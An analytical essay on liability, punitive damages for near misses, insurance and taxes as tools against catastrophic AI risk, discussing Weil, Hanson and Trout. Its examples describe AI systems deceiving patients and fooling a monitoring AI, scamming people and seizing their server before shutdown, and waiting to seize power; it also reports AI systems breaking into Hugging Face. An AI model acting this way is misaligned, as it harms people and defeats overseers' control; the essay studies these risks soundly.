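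They prefer a simpler scheme in which the firm pays the average harm, $28 million in this example, for every accident, whatever its size. The firm has the same incentive, and the court needs to know only the average. The scheme also bankrupts fewer firms, since the $40 million firm can pay $28 million every time. But the victims of a large accident would collect far less than the firm could pay. To calculate the average, a court would also have to estimate how often the large accident happens, which is hard when it has never happened.

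### When the firm can limit the harm

In those examples the firm's care affects how often accidents happen, but luck determines how bad they are. This is often true of airlines, since careful pilots crash less often but their crashes do about as much harm as those of careless pilots. Other precautions, such as lifeboats, make accidents less severe.

Liability gives a firm no reason to make a disaster less severe if the firm would go bankrupt either way. Suppose an emergency measure would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion. If the disaster has a 0.2% annual chance of happening, the measure is worth $1.6 billion a year to society. But the firm would lose $100 billion with or without the measure, so the measure would save it nothing.

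The outcome is different if a safety measure would reduce the harm to an amount the firm can pay. If the $40 million firm has a fixed 2% chance of an accident each year, a containment system that reduces the harm from $100 million to $20 million would save society an average of $1.6 million a year. With ordinary damages, the system reduces the firm's expected liability from $0.8 million to $0.4 million a year, so the firm will spend up to $0.4 million a year on it. If the court doubles damages, the firm loses all $40 million in an accident even with the system, so it will spend nothing on it.

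Punitive damages make the problem worse here because they take away the reward for keeping the harm small. Boyd and Ingberman proposed charging less than the harm in such cases. If the court halves damages, the contained accident costs the firm $10 million and the uncontained one still costs it everything, so the firm will spend up to $0.6 million on containment. However, a firm rich enough to pay in full would also get the discount, and would take less care than it should.

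Most precautions probably make accidents both rarer and less severe, as a speed limit for lorries carrying petrol does. A court that wants to use small accidents to deter large ones therefore has to ask whether an accident was small by luck or because the firm had paid for good containment. If containment kept it small, a punitive award penalises the spending that society most wants.

### Limited liability and insurance

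Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they have invested in a company, but its victims ordinarily cannot claim the shareholders' other property. Even if a billionaire owns the $40 million firm, the victims of a $100 million accident can collect at most $40 million from it.

Companies can reduce the assets they have at stake. A group worth $400 million can place a dangerous plant in a subsidiary worth $40 million, so that an accident at the plant endangers only a tenth of the group's assets. A firm can also borrow against its property and pay the cash out to its owners, which leaves less for accident victims because secured lenders ordinarily collect first. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a shareholder, such as a parent company, pay a subsidiary's damages. Some legal scholars would go further and make all shareholders liable for a company's torts in proportion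 to their holdings. The shareholders of a large company may together be much richer than the company, so this rule could allow damages to cover more of the harm from a catastrophe, though collecting from millions of shareholders would be difficult.

Insurance could also increase the amount available to pay damages, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. Shavell describes an injurer with $30,000 in assets who could cause $100,000 in harm. If he buys full coverage, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would not have borne. If an insurer charged the $40 million firm a fair premium that reflected its precautions, the firm would spend $1.5 million a year, with $1 million going to coverage and $0.5 million to the precaution. With neither, its expected cost is only $0.8 million a year.

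A firm that cares only about its average costs will therefore buy no coverage. Shavell finds that a risk-averse firm will buy coverage only if its assets are above a critical level. Below that level, the firm would rather risk losing everything than pay the premium.

The lack of insurance matters for safety because an insurer that could observe the precaution would charge the firm $2 million a year without it and $1 million with it, saving the firm twice what the precaution cost. If the insurer could not observe the precaution, coverage could make the firm less careful, since it would no longer have even its own $40 million at risk. This loss of care is the main difficulty for proposals to make insurance compulsory. In the trillion-dollar case, there may be no insurer that could pay the claim at any premium.

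### Negligence and limited assets

Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives a judgment-proof firm, like one that escapes some of its liability, a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. Under negligence, the firm with $40 million in assets expects to pay $0.8 million a year in damages if it is careless and none if it takes the $0.5 million precaution, so it takes the precaution. Assets of $25 million are enough to make the precaution worthwhile, compared with $50 million under strict liability.

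That is not enough in the trillion-dollar case. A careless firm with $100 billion expects to pay $200 million a year, which is less than the $500 million precaution. It would need $250 billion for a negligence rule to make it careful, even if courts never made mistakes.

The advantage of negligence also shrinks if courts excuse the firm from paying for accidents that the precaution would not have prevented. Carelessness then costs the $40 million firm only $0.4 million a year in expected liability, so it again skips the $0.5 million precaution. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that in this case negligence does no better than strict liability in the simple model.

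### When firms take too much care

Limited assets do not always lead to too little care. In the examples so far, spending on precautions does not reduce what the firm can pay its victims. If the money comes out of the same assets, a firm with assets y that spends x on care has y – x left, and it minimises x + p(x)(y – x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident. Shavell explains that an extra dollar of care then costs the firm only 1 – p(x), because if an accident happens, the victims would have taken that dollar anyway.

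A dollar of care costs the firm 50 cents if the chance of an accident is 50%, and 99.8 cents if the chance is 0.2%. At 50 cents, the firm may spend more on care than is best for society. The discount is trivial for rare catastrophes, and Shavell notes that it does not lead to excessive care when accidents are unlikely.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, give a second reason, which applies even when accidents are rare. A firm may save money by going without measures that limit the harm, and then spend more on preventing accidents. If the $40 million firm goes without containment, an accident will cost it all $40 million, instead of the $20 million of harm the accident would have done with containment. The firm therefore spends more on prevention than would be worthwhile if it had installed containment, as it should have. A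 shipowner might similarly carry no lifeboats and buy the best navigation equipment available, so that shipwrecks are less likely but kill more of the passengers.

These effects complicate the case for negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) finds that when care costs money, a judgment-proof injurer can take more care under strict liability than under negligence. This is because the discount on care is worth more to a firm that is more likely to have to pay damages. A strictly liable firm pays for every accident it causes, while a negligent firm may avoid paying for accidents that care would not have prevented. For a very unlikely accident, however, the discount is close to zero under either rule.

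### Fear of ruin, and harm that leaves nobody to sue

The people who run a firm may be more averse to risk than the model assumes. A founder may have nearly all her wealth in the company, and its managers may expect that if it fails they will never work in the industry again. Criminal penalties can add to their fear, and Shavell suggests imprisonment as a way to deter people with too few assets for damages to work.

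In the trillion-dollar case, only very cautious managers would buy the $500 million precaution, because they would have to consider losing the $100 billion company as bad as losing $500 billion. Shareholders who own small pieces of many companies have less to fear from one company's failure and may press managers to take more risk. Fear of ruin also gives the company little reason to make a disaster less severe, because $200 billion of harm would bankrupt it just as $1 trillion would.

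An extreme catastrophe could destroy the courts or kill the people who would have sued. The firm would then pay nothing, however large its assets. Trout notes that governments could not pay for harm on this scale either, so a public guarantee would not help the victims.

In such cases, liability can even reward the wrong choice. Suppose the firm with $100 billion could spend money to turn a disaster that no court would survive into one that did $1 trillion of harm. If the chance of the disaster were 0.2% a year, the change would raise the firm's expected annual liability from zero to $200 million. Its managers would still have a strong personal reason to make the change, because the original disaster could kill everyone, including them and the people they care about. But they would have the same reason if the law provided for no damages.

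## Theory: punitive damages for near misses by AI systems

If a catastrophe would bankrupt an AI developer or destroy the courts, the developer can pay for that risk only before the catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes making the developer pay after a near miss, a smaller harm that could have been far worse. The developer would owe the victims of the near miss ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages for the larger harm, weighted by the chance that it would have happened.

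The idea resembles Boyd and Ingberman's extra charge for small accidents, except that the large accident has never happened. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), a summary of the article, Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on a risk that did not materialise.

### The clinical trial

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. When the system has trouble recruiting participants honestly, it deceives and coerces patients into taking part instead of telling the people in charge, and it hides what it has done. It also fools a less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

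The system is misaligned, meaning that it does not do what the people who deployed it want. They learned this from a drug trial that harmed the patients but could have been much worse. Perhaps the system had narrow goals or a short time horizon. A system equally willing to deceive but with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. Before deployment, the developer probably could not have been confident that its system would fail in the milder way.

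Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages are $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages are then 200 times compensatory damages, a ratio far above what American courts usually allow.

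Weil gave another example in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). An AI system scams people on the internet to build up resources and takes over the server it runs on before its operators manage to shut it down. The people it scammed could sue for their losses, and the court could ask how close the system came to doing something much worse.

The victims have to win their case before a court can award punitive damages. Under current negligence law, they would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries, and Weil notes that declining to build or deploy the system does not count. He therefore combines punitive damages with strict liability for developers of systems that are hard to predict or control.

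The main parts of Weil's proposal have changed little. Harvard Law School's announcement of his February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, lists strict liability, compulsory insurance that rises with a system's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, all of which were already in the 2024 summary. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), Weil turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. He calls for three changes to make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct as well as for catastrophic risks.

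The bigger change since 2024 is that such incidents have now happened. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes how OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other services. The only data known to have been compromised were the answers to a test of hacking ability, which were fairly harmless, but he points out that more sensitive targets are easy to imagine.

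### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the developer or its insurers to pay for. In the clinical-trial example, it is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. A court needs a cutoff to decide which harms are that large. N excludes harms below the cutoff because ordinary compensation covers them. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion, although his article had assumed a cutoff of $1 trillion. He would start with a low cutoff and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more insurance.

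CP is the harm this plaintiff suffered, and CT is the total payable harm from the developer's conduct. The plaintiff's share is CP divided by CT, which is $100,000 out of $10 million, or 1%.

The last two terms are elasticities. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If measures that halve the expected harm to the plaintiff would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all the payable harms. When all the patients' injuries have the same elasticity, EP/EA is 1 and each patient receives $2 billion × 1% × 1, or $20 million.

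Suppose instead that only 50 of the patients fell ill because the system deceived them, and the other 50 because it made ordinary mistakes with their doses. Preventing the deception would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, so EP is 1 for the first 50 patients. Preventing the dosing mistakes would do much less, so EP is 0.2 for the others. The average is 0.6. Each of the first 50 patients receives about $33.3 million, and each of the others about $6.7 million.

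The developer still pays $2 billion. Because the formula divides each elasticity by the average, the elasticities determine how the plaintiffs share the punitive damages but don't change the total. Even if EP were 0.01 for every patient, so that preventing their injuries would barely reduce the risk of catastrophe, the total would be $2 billion. Weil told a commenter on his summary that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also reduced the larger risk. The formula doesn't fit well with that statement, and a court would need an extra rule, such as a minimum elasticity, to limit damages in this way.

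### Expected harm or actual harm

Weil defines CT as the total payable harm *expected* from the developer's conduct. Later in the same post, he says that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system has actually done, since the developer will presumably withdraw the system once it has failed. The clinical-trial example uses the actual harm of $10 million. Expected and actual harm are the same if the near miss was certain to happen, but otherwise they differ greatly.

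Suppose that, when the developer deployed the system, the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong and doing $10 million of harm, so the expected payable harm was $1 million. If CT is this expected harm of $1 million, each patient's $100,000 is a tenth of it, so each patient receives $200 million and the developer pays $20 billion in punitive damages. The developer had a 10% chance of paying this, so its expected payment was $2 billion, which equals N. If CT is the actual $10 million, the developer pays $2 billion after a near miss, and its expected payment was only $200 million.

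If q is the chance of a near miss and CT is expected harm, the total award is N/q and the expected payment is q × N/q = N. If CT is actual harm, the award is N and the expected payment is qN. The award of N/q applies the ordinary damage multiplier, with the chance of a near miss replacing the chance of being held liable.

Weil's stated goal is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. A court has to use expected harm to achieve this, unless near misses are nearly certain. If the court used actual harm instead and the chance of a near miss were 10%, a developer would spend at most ten cents to remove a dollar of expected catastrophic harm.

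Using expected harm for CT also keeps the award in proportion to the near miss. Suppose somebody stops the trial after one patient has suffered $1,000 of harm. If CT is actual harm, that patient's share is 100% and the award is $2 billion. If CT is the expected $1 million, the patient's share is 0.1% and the award is $2 million. According to the introduction to *Liability for AI Harms*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Weil, his proposal could make even small incidents costly enough to threaten the survival of major AI companies. A $1,000 injury could be such an incident if CT were actual harm.

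The drawback of using expected harm is that the court has to estimate how likely the near miss was. Weil thinks CT should not be too difficult to estimate, but this is true only for harm that has already happened.

### How likely a near miss has to be

A developer cannot pay an award of N/q that exceeds everything it has, and this sets a limit on the whole approach. The limit is an inference from Weil's formula and does not come from his own work. If the developer's assets are A, it can pay in full only if N/q is no more than A, so q must be at least N/A. With N at $2 billion and assets of $100 billion, a near miss must have a probability of at least 2%. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because the developer also has to pay compensatory damages.)

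The table shows how this developer's expected payment depends on the chance of a near miss.

| Chance of a near miss | Award if CT is expected harm | Expected payment | Expected payment if CT is actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 2% | $100 billion | $2 billion | $40 million |
| 1% | $200 billion (developer can pay $100 billion) | $1 billion | $20 million |
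| 0.1% | $2 trillion (developer can pay $100 billion) | $100 million | $2 million |

Suppose the chance of a near miss is 10% and the court bases punitive damages on expected harm. A safety measure that halved the catastrophic risk would save the developer $1 billion in expected punitive damages. A measure that halved only the chance of a near miss would save it nothing, because the award would double to $40 billion. The developer therefore has a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk but little reason to suppress near misses.

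When the chance of a near miss is 1%, these incentives reverse. Halving the catastrophic risk would lower the award from $200 billion to $100 billion, but the developer has only $100 billion, so it would save nothing. Halving the chance of a near miss would save it $500 million in expected damages without making the catastrophe any less likely.

Insurance relaxes the limit. An extra $10 billion of cover would lower the required chance of a near miss from 2% to about 1.8%, while an extra $100 billion would lower it to 1%. *Foom Liability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests requiring the most ambitious AI labs to carry roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance.

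The limit is much tighter for human extinction. Weil gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, for which the developer would owe a millionth of the value of everything lost. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil on AXRP, mentioned that US regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, even without counting future generations, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. A developer worth $100 billion could pay the full N/q only if the chance of a near miss was at least 80%. If the chance of extinction was one in 500,000, N would be $160 billion, and the developer could not pay it even if a near miss was certain.

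Weil accepted in the same interview that an award could be too big to collect, giving the example of a system with a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Judging by the arithmetic, awards would probably become too big to collect at far smaller risks. His proposal works better for trillion-dollar disasters than for extinction, the case he uses to introduce the formula.

### Catastrophes without near misses

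Some catastrophes may have no smaller version. An AI system able to seize power might also realize that it should wait until it was almost sure to succeed. People who expect AI to improve itself very suddenly have particular reason to think there would be no smaller version, because the system would soon go from having some chance of success to being nearly certain of it. Filan worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it.

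Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the punitive damages he proposes will not give developers enough reason to reduce an uninsurable risk if it is unlikely to produce near misses. Trout raises the related concern that courts may struggle to find smaller harms correlated with the uninsurable ones.

Weil replied on AXRP that near misses do not need to be common, as long as developers expect a high probability of at least one from a given system before any catastrophe. If the threat of punitive damages makes developers careful enough, there may never be a case. He also gives reasons to expect some near misses even from dangerous systems. A system whose only goal is to finish its current task may not try to avoid being caught afterwards, and a system may also try something ambitious and fail. It may have a reason to act early if it expects further training to change its goals.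 Even if one system has no near misses, a slightly different one might, so a developer that cannot predict exactly what it will build still has to guard against them.

These replies are reasonable for clumsy or short-sighted systems but weaker for the most capable ones, which would do the most harm and may be the least likely to show early signs of danger. Weil says he doesn't know how the probabilities of different sizes of harm compare. In the $2 billion example, his proposal can work when the chance of a near miss is as low as 2%, but no one has a reliable estimate of that chance for any AI system.

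The formula also gives punitive damages for a near miss only if someone has been injured. Suppose the police arrest a group that has used an AI system to design a bioweapon, and nobody has fallen ill. People learn a lot about the system's dangers from the incident, but no one has an injury to sue over. CP is zero for everyone, so the formula gives no punitive damages.

### Preventing near misses, or hiding them

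Developers might respond by preventing near misses without reducing the danger. Weil calls this a Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people try to improve the measure itself. The developer in the clinical-trial example could forbid customers to use its system for recruiting patients. This would cost little and prevent that particular lawsuit, but it would not reduce the system's tendency to deceive people.

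Weil answers that the formula should put heavy weight on the elasticities, so that developers pay most for injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This helps when developers can choose which kinds of injury to prevent. But the elasticities only affect how an award is divided after an injury has occurred, so a developer that prevented all the injuries without reducing the catastrophic risk would pay no damages.

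In the post that sets out the formula, Weil also says that reducing payable harm without reducing N would not lower a developer's expected punitive damages unless it eliminated payable harm altogether. If CT is actual harm, this is true of measures that make a near miss less severe, since the award stays at $2 billion. But it is false for measures that make near misses rarer, which would lower the expected payment, qN, even when the developer could afford any award.

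If CT is expected harm, a developer rich enough to pay N/q gains nothing from making near misses rarer, but only if the court knows they have become rarer. Suppose the developer cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5%, but the court still believes it is 10%. The award stays at $20 billion, so the developer's expected payment falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

Whether punitive damages for near misses also reduce the larger risk depends on which precautions are cheapest for developers. Training that stops a system from deceiving patients might also stop it from deceiving anyone else, and then work on near misses would reduce the larger risk too. Weil sees no strong reason to expect cheap precautions to work only on small harms, but the technology is still changing and he allows that he could be wrong. A commenter on his summary pointed out that everyone else learns about a danger from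 small incidents, so an ideal policy would not discourage the early ones on a path to a large disaster.

Hiding a near miss has no such benefit. Detection is already poor, and a $20 billion liability would give developers a reason to keep quiet. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until nearly a week afterwards, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In the formula, q has to be the chance of a near miss that somebody discovers, traces to the developer and proves in court. If 10% of deployments lead to near misses but only one near miss in five ends in a successful lawsuit, q is 2%, which is exactly the limit for the developer with $100 billion.

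The size of the award also affects the chance that the developer is held liable. A patient with $100,000 of injuries might struggle to pay for a search through an AI company's records, but a patient with a claim worth $20 million can easily find a law firm to finance one. The developer can also spend more on its defence. Trout suspects that developers may find powerful legal teams a more reliable investment than safety measures. If the award is $20 billion and the developer expects to pay it one time in ten, lawyers who halve its chance of losing save it an expected $1 billion without changing the catastrophic risk. A court could offset this with a larger award, but only if it knew how much difference the lawyers made.

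### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

To calculate N, a court needs the probability of an event that has never occurred. Weil suggests using evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluators would list the routes by which the system might cause a catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that the system would take it if capable. Multiplying both chances by the size of the harm gives the expected harm from that route. Adding up the routes gives a minimum value for N, because the evaluators may have missed some.

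For example, evaluators might find a 20% chance that a system can disable a country's power grid and a 1% chance that it would do so if it could. If the harm would be $1 trillion, this route contributes $2 billion to N. The second probability is harder to measure. Suppose the system never attacks the grid in 1,000 independent tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the route's contribution could be anywhere from zero to $600 million. Even this range assumes that the system behaves in real use as it does in tests.

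Weil has a good reply to the general complaint that nobody can estimate such risks: every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator deciding how strict a rule should be must weigh the same danger before the system has failed, whereas a jury decides afterward and knows how it failed.

N is supposed to be the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer decided to train or deploy the system, given the information the developer had or should have had. Weil therefore says that evaluators may use the near miss to choose which routes to examine, but should not raise or lower their probabilities because of it. On AXRP, he acknowledged that the way a system failed can show something about what its developer knew or should have known. These two positions are consistent, but jurors would have to treat the failure as evidence of what the developer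 could have learned in advance, while ignoring the fact that it happened.

The elasticities may be even harder to estimate. Estimating one means working out what the developer would have done to prevent the patients' injuries and how much that would have reduced the chance of a catastrophe. EP might be close to zero if the cheapest precaution was a ban on recruiting patients, but close to 1 if it was better training against deception. Each side could hire experts to defend its preferred precaution. Weil describes in some detail how model evaluations could be used to estimate N, but says less about how to measure EP and EA.

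Trout expects the courts' estimates to be improvised and highly variable, and to leave out much of the relevant information. He would instead have developers pay the government a fee before they train a system, with the amount depending on surveys of experts. Weil responds to worries about jury error by arguing that individual juries don't have to be accurate. Developers respond to the award they expect, so errors in both directions will roughly cancel out as long as juries have no systematic bias.

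This holds only while the developer can pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $80 billion, and juries are equally likely to set it at $40 billion or $120 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $100 billion in assets can pay only $100 billion of the larger award, so it pays $70 billion on average. The closer the correct award is to the developer's total assets, the more the developer gains from unpredictable juries.

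### Staged and exaggerated claims

Each patient in the clinical-trial example receives $20.1 million for $100,000 of harm. Awards like this would give plaintiffs a strong motive to exaggerate how dangerous a system was. Someone might deliberately let an AI system injure them slightly and claim that it could have hurt millions of people.

Using expected harm for CT is a partial safeguard, since a small injury then brings a small share of the total. Courts could also refuse punitive damages to anyone who provoked the system into causing the injury. A more general solution is to give victims only part of what the developer pays. The developer's incentive depends only on how much it pays, so most of the money could go elsewhere. If the patients kept 5% of the punitive damages, each would receive $1 million, still ten times the harm. This reduces the gain from a false claim, but it also gives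 honest victims less reason to sue, and fewer lawsuits would lower q.

### Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar proposal before Weil's article. "Foom" is a nickname for the idea that an AI system might suddenly improve itself until it was far more powerful than anything else. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson suggests strict liability for certain harms involving AI, with damages set by a fixed formula:

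D = (M + H) × F^k

D is the total the developer owes and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, an amount added to the harm in every case, and F, a number greater than 1. The exponent, k (Hanson writes N), is the number of conditions on a list of eight that contributed to the harm. Some of them describe the system:

- it improves itself
- it acts as an agent
- it handles a wide range of tasks
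- its values have changed greatly

The others concern what it or its owner did:

- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose lawmakers set M at $10 million and F at 3. If the system in the clinical trial met three of the conditions, the developer would owe $20 million × 27, or $540 million. If the system's owner had also monitored it negligently, it would meet four conditions and the developer would owe $1.62 billion. If it met all eight, the developer would owe about $131 billion.

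Hanson's formula needs no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. A developer can read the list in advance and see that better monitoring would cut its bill by two-thirds, a much clearer signal than the threat of a jury's estimate of N. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for predicting that AI will destroy humanity, said he could see the scheme helping if it were enforced worldwide. In a note added in June 2024, Hanson proposed limiting the share of the money that goes to the victims.

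Weil doubted that Hanson's formula would limit the discretion of judges and juries, which he said was Hanson's reason for wanting a formula. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system that had improved itself slightly counted as self-improving. With F at 3, deciding that it did would triple the award. Weil also found it arbitrary to give all eight conditions equal weight. And because the formula contains no probabilities, the developers of two systems that met the same conditions and did the same harm would pay the same damages, even if one system was a hundred times more likely to cause a catastrophe.

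Weil would rather have courts aim at the catastrophic risk itself and accept rough estimates. But he told AXRP that if somebody found a good formula whose terms were easy to estimate, a legislature could require juries to use it. He did not know what such a formula would look like.

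## Theory: insurance, taxes and safety rules as alternatives

A court can award punitive damages only after somebody has suffered harm, and the firm can pay them only from what it still owns. Before any harm occurs, governments can bar firms from a dangerous business unless they hold enough money, make them buy insurance, charge them for the risk they create, or order particular precautions.

Shavell (1984) compares liability with safety rules by asking whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Firms often know their own operations best, and courts have nothing to do until an accident happens, so liability works well for ordinary accidents. The case for rules is stronger for large hazards to health and the environment, where a firm may be unable to pay or may never be sued.

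The table compares these tools with punitive damages for near misses.

| Tool | Who must know the size of the risk | When the firm pays | Whether limited assets defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | The court and the firm | After a smaller harm | Yes, if near misses are too unlikely |
| Minimum assets or a bond | The firm, and the state when it sets the amount | It sets money aside first and pays after the harm | Yes, if no firm can set aside enough |
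| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Every year, as a premium | Only for harm above the policy limit |
| Tax on expected harm | The state | Every year | Only if the firm cannot pay the tax |
| Safety rule | The regulator, which must also know what precautions cost | When it complies | No, but the firm may be unable to pay fines |

### Minimum assets and bonds

In the $100 million accident example, a firm needs assets of $50 million before the $0.5 million precaution is worth buying. The state could bar any firm with less from the business. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm. A firm that can pay for nearly all the harm is almost as careful as one that can pay for all of it, so excluding it would lose the benefits of its work and prevent very little harm.

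Any such requirement also excludes some poorer firms that ought to operate. If the $40 million firm's business brought in $3 million a year, society would gain $1 million a year even without the precaution, but a $50 million requirement would force the firm to close.

Shavell assumes that care makes accidents less likely, whereas Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume that it makes them less severe. They find that it can be best to ban from the activity everyone who could not pay in full for the harm. Their assumption fits a disaster that a firm could contain but has no reason to, because it would go bankrupt either way.

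A bond is money that the firm deposits in advance for victims to claim. It stops the owners from moving assets out of reach, and nobody outside the firm has to estimate the probability of an accident. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes something similar for businesses run by AI agents, which would have to post collateral or buy insurance before anyone could trust them. But a bond for a $1 trillion disaster would be ten times the total assets of the firm with $100 billion.

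### Compulsory insurance

Shavell's article gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected liability is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. A precaution that cuts the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point then saves him $500 in premiums, whereas without insurance it would save him $100 in expected liability.

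That saving exists only if the insurer can observe the precaution. If it can't, insurance makes the buyer less careful, and paying the premium also leaves him with less to lose. Shavell shows that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but may be worse when they can't. His 2005 survey adds that, when they can't, the state may do better to forbid liability insurance.

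Even an insurer that cannot check a firm's precautions can stop the firm from doing too much of a dangerous activity. Suppose the $40 million firm's business earns $1.7 million a year before the cost of care and accidents. Uninsured, the firm skips the precaution and keeps operating, and society loses $0.3 million a year. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can check the precaution, the firm spends $0.5 million on it and $1 million on the premium. The firm stays open and society gains $0.2 million a year. An insurer that cannot check has to charge $2 million, so the firm closes. Society misses the $0.2 million gain but avoids the $0.3 million loss from careless operation.

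It is unclear how much an insurer could see inside an AI company. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that whoever has the best live record of what AI agents do, including their near misses, can price the risk and reduce it. It suggests charging a premium for each use, which would be higher when the work is harder to check. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that past claims will be a poor guide to risk, because the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone doubles about every four months. They think insurers can offer cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the insurers cooperate, for example by sharing data on incidents. They expect the worst risks to need other arrangements, such as government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens.

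Insurance could also make punitive damages more effective by giving the firm more money to pay them. However, Shavell notes that some American jurisdictions forbid insurance against punitive damages. Those jurisdictions would have to change their rules to adopt Weil's combination of punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

### Trout's capped liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes strict liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. The proposal is modeled on the American scheme for nuclear power.

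Trout argues that a cap keeps premiums affordable, and that every firm's liability is already capped in practice because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A legal cap set well above the firm's assets, with insurance behind it, would therefore make the firm pay for more of the risk than it does now. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less.

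The trillion-dollar example gives a reason to doubt this. With $200 billion of cover, a 0.2% annual risk of disaster costs $400 million a year in premiums. The precaution that halves the risk would save $200 million in premiums but costs $500 million, so the firm would still skip it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the cover reached $500 billion.

Insurance has another advantage if developers misjudge their risks. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is impossible will ignore the threat of damages, including punitive damages, but it still has to pay the premium. The firms that race ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger. This would be a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize.

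In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout sets out when insurance reduces harm overall. There must be a problem that an insurer could correct, such as firms that cannot pay damages, expect a government rescue or have overconfident founders. The insurer's efforts to prevent losses must also outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages, and often they do not. Competing insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide information.

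For frontier AI, Trout favours an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and a few major developers. He wants a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a reason to monitor the other developers. He would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one firm they insure, because they leave the risk with that firm. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

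### Charging for the risk in advance

A tax on expected harm can make a firm pay for a risk even when its assets wouldn't cover the harm itself. In an example from Shavell's survey, a firm with $100,000 in assets creates pollution that has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could pay only a tenth of that harm, but it could pay a tax equal to the expected harm, $10,000.

The same is true of the firm with $100 billion and a 0.2% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It would owe $2 billion a year in tax, or $1 billion if it bought the $500 million precaution, so it would buy the precaution. Punitive damages could give it the same incentive only if a near miss had at least a 2% chance of happening, whereas the tax doesn't depend on near misses. A tax can also exceed what a firm owns, but because it is due in advance, a firm that can't pay it has to stop operating instead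 of carrying on until the disaster, as it could if it only faced damages it couldn't pay.

The weakness of a tax is that the state has to know the expected harm and lower the tax when the firm becomes safer. Ordinary liability avoids this problem, but punitive damages for near misses do not, because the court has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Weil thinks a tax suits climate change better than AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds a fairly well understood amount of risk, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. With AI, he expects that tracing a harm to the system that caused it will be easier than estimating how much risk each of a developer's decisions adds.

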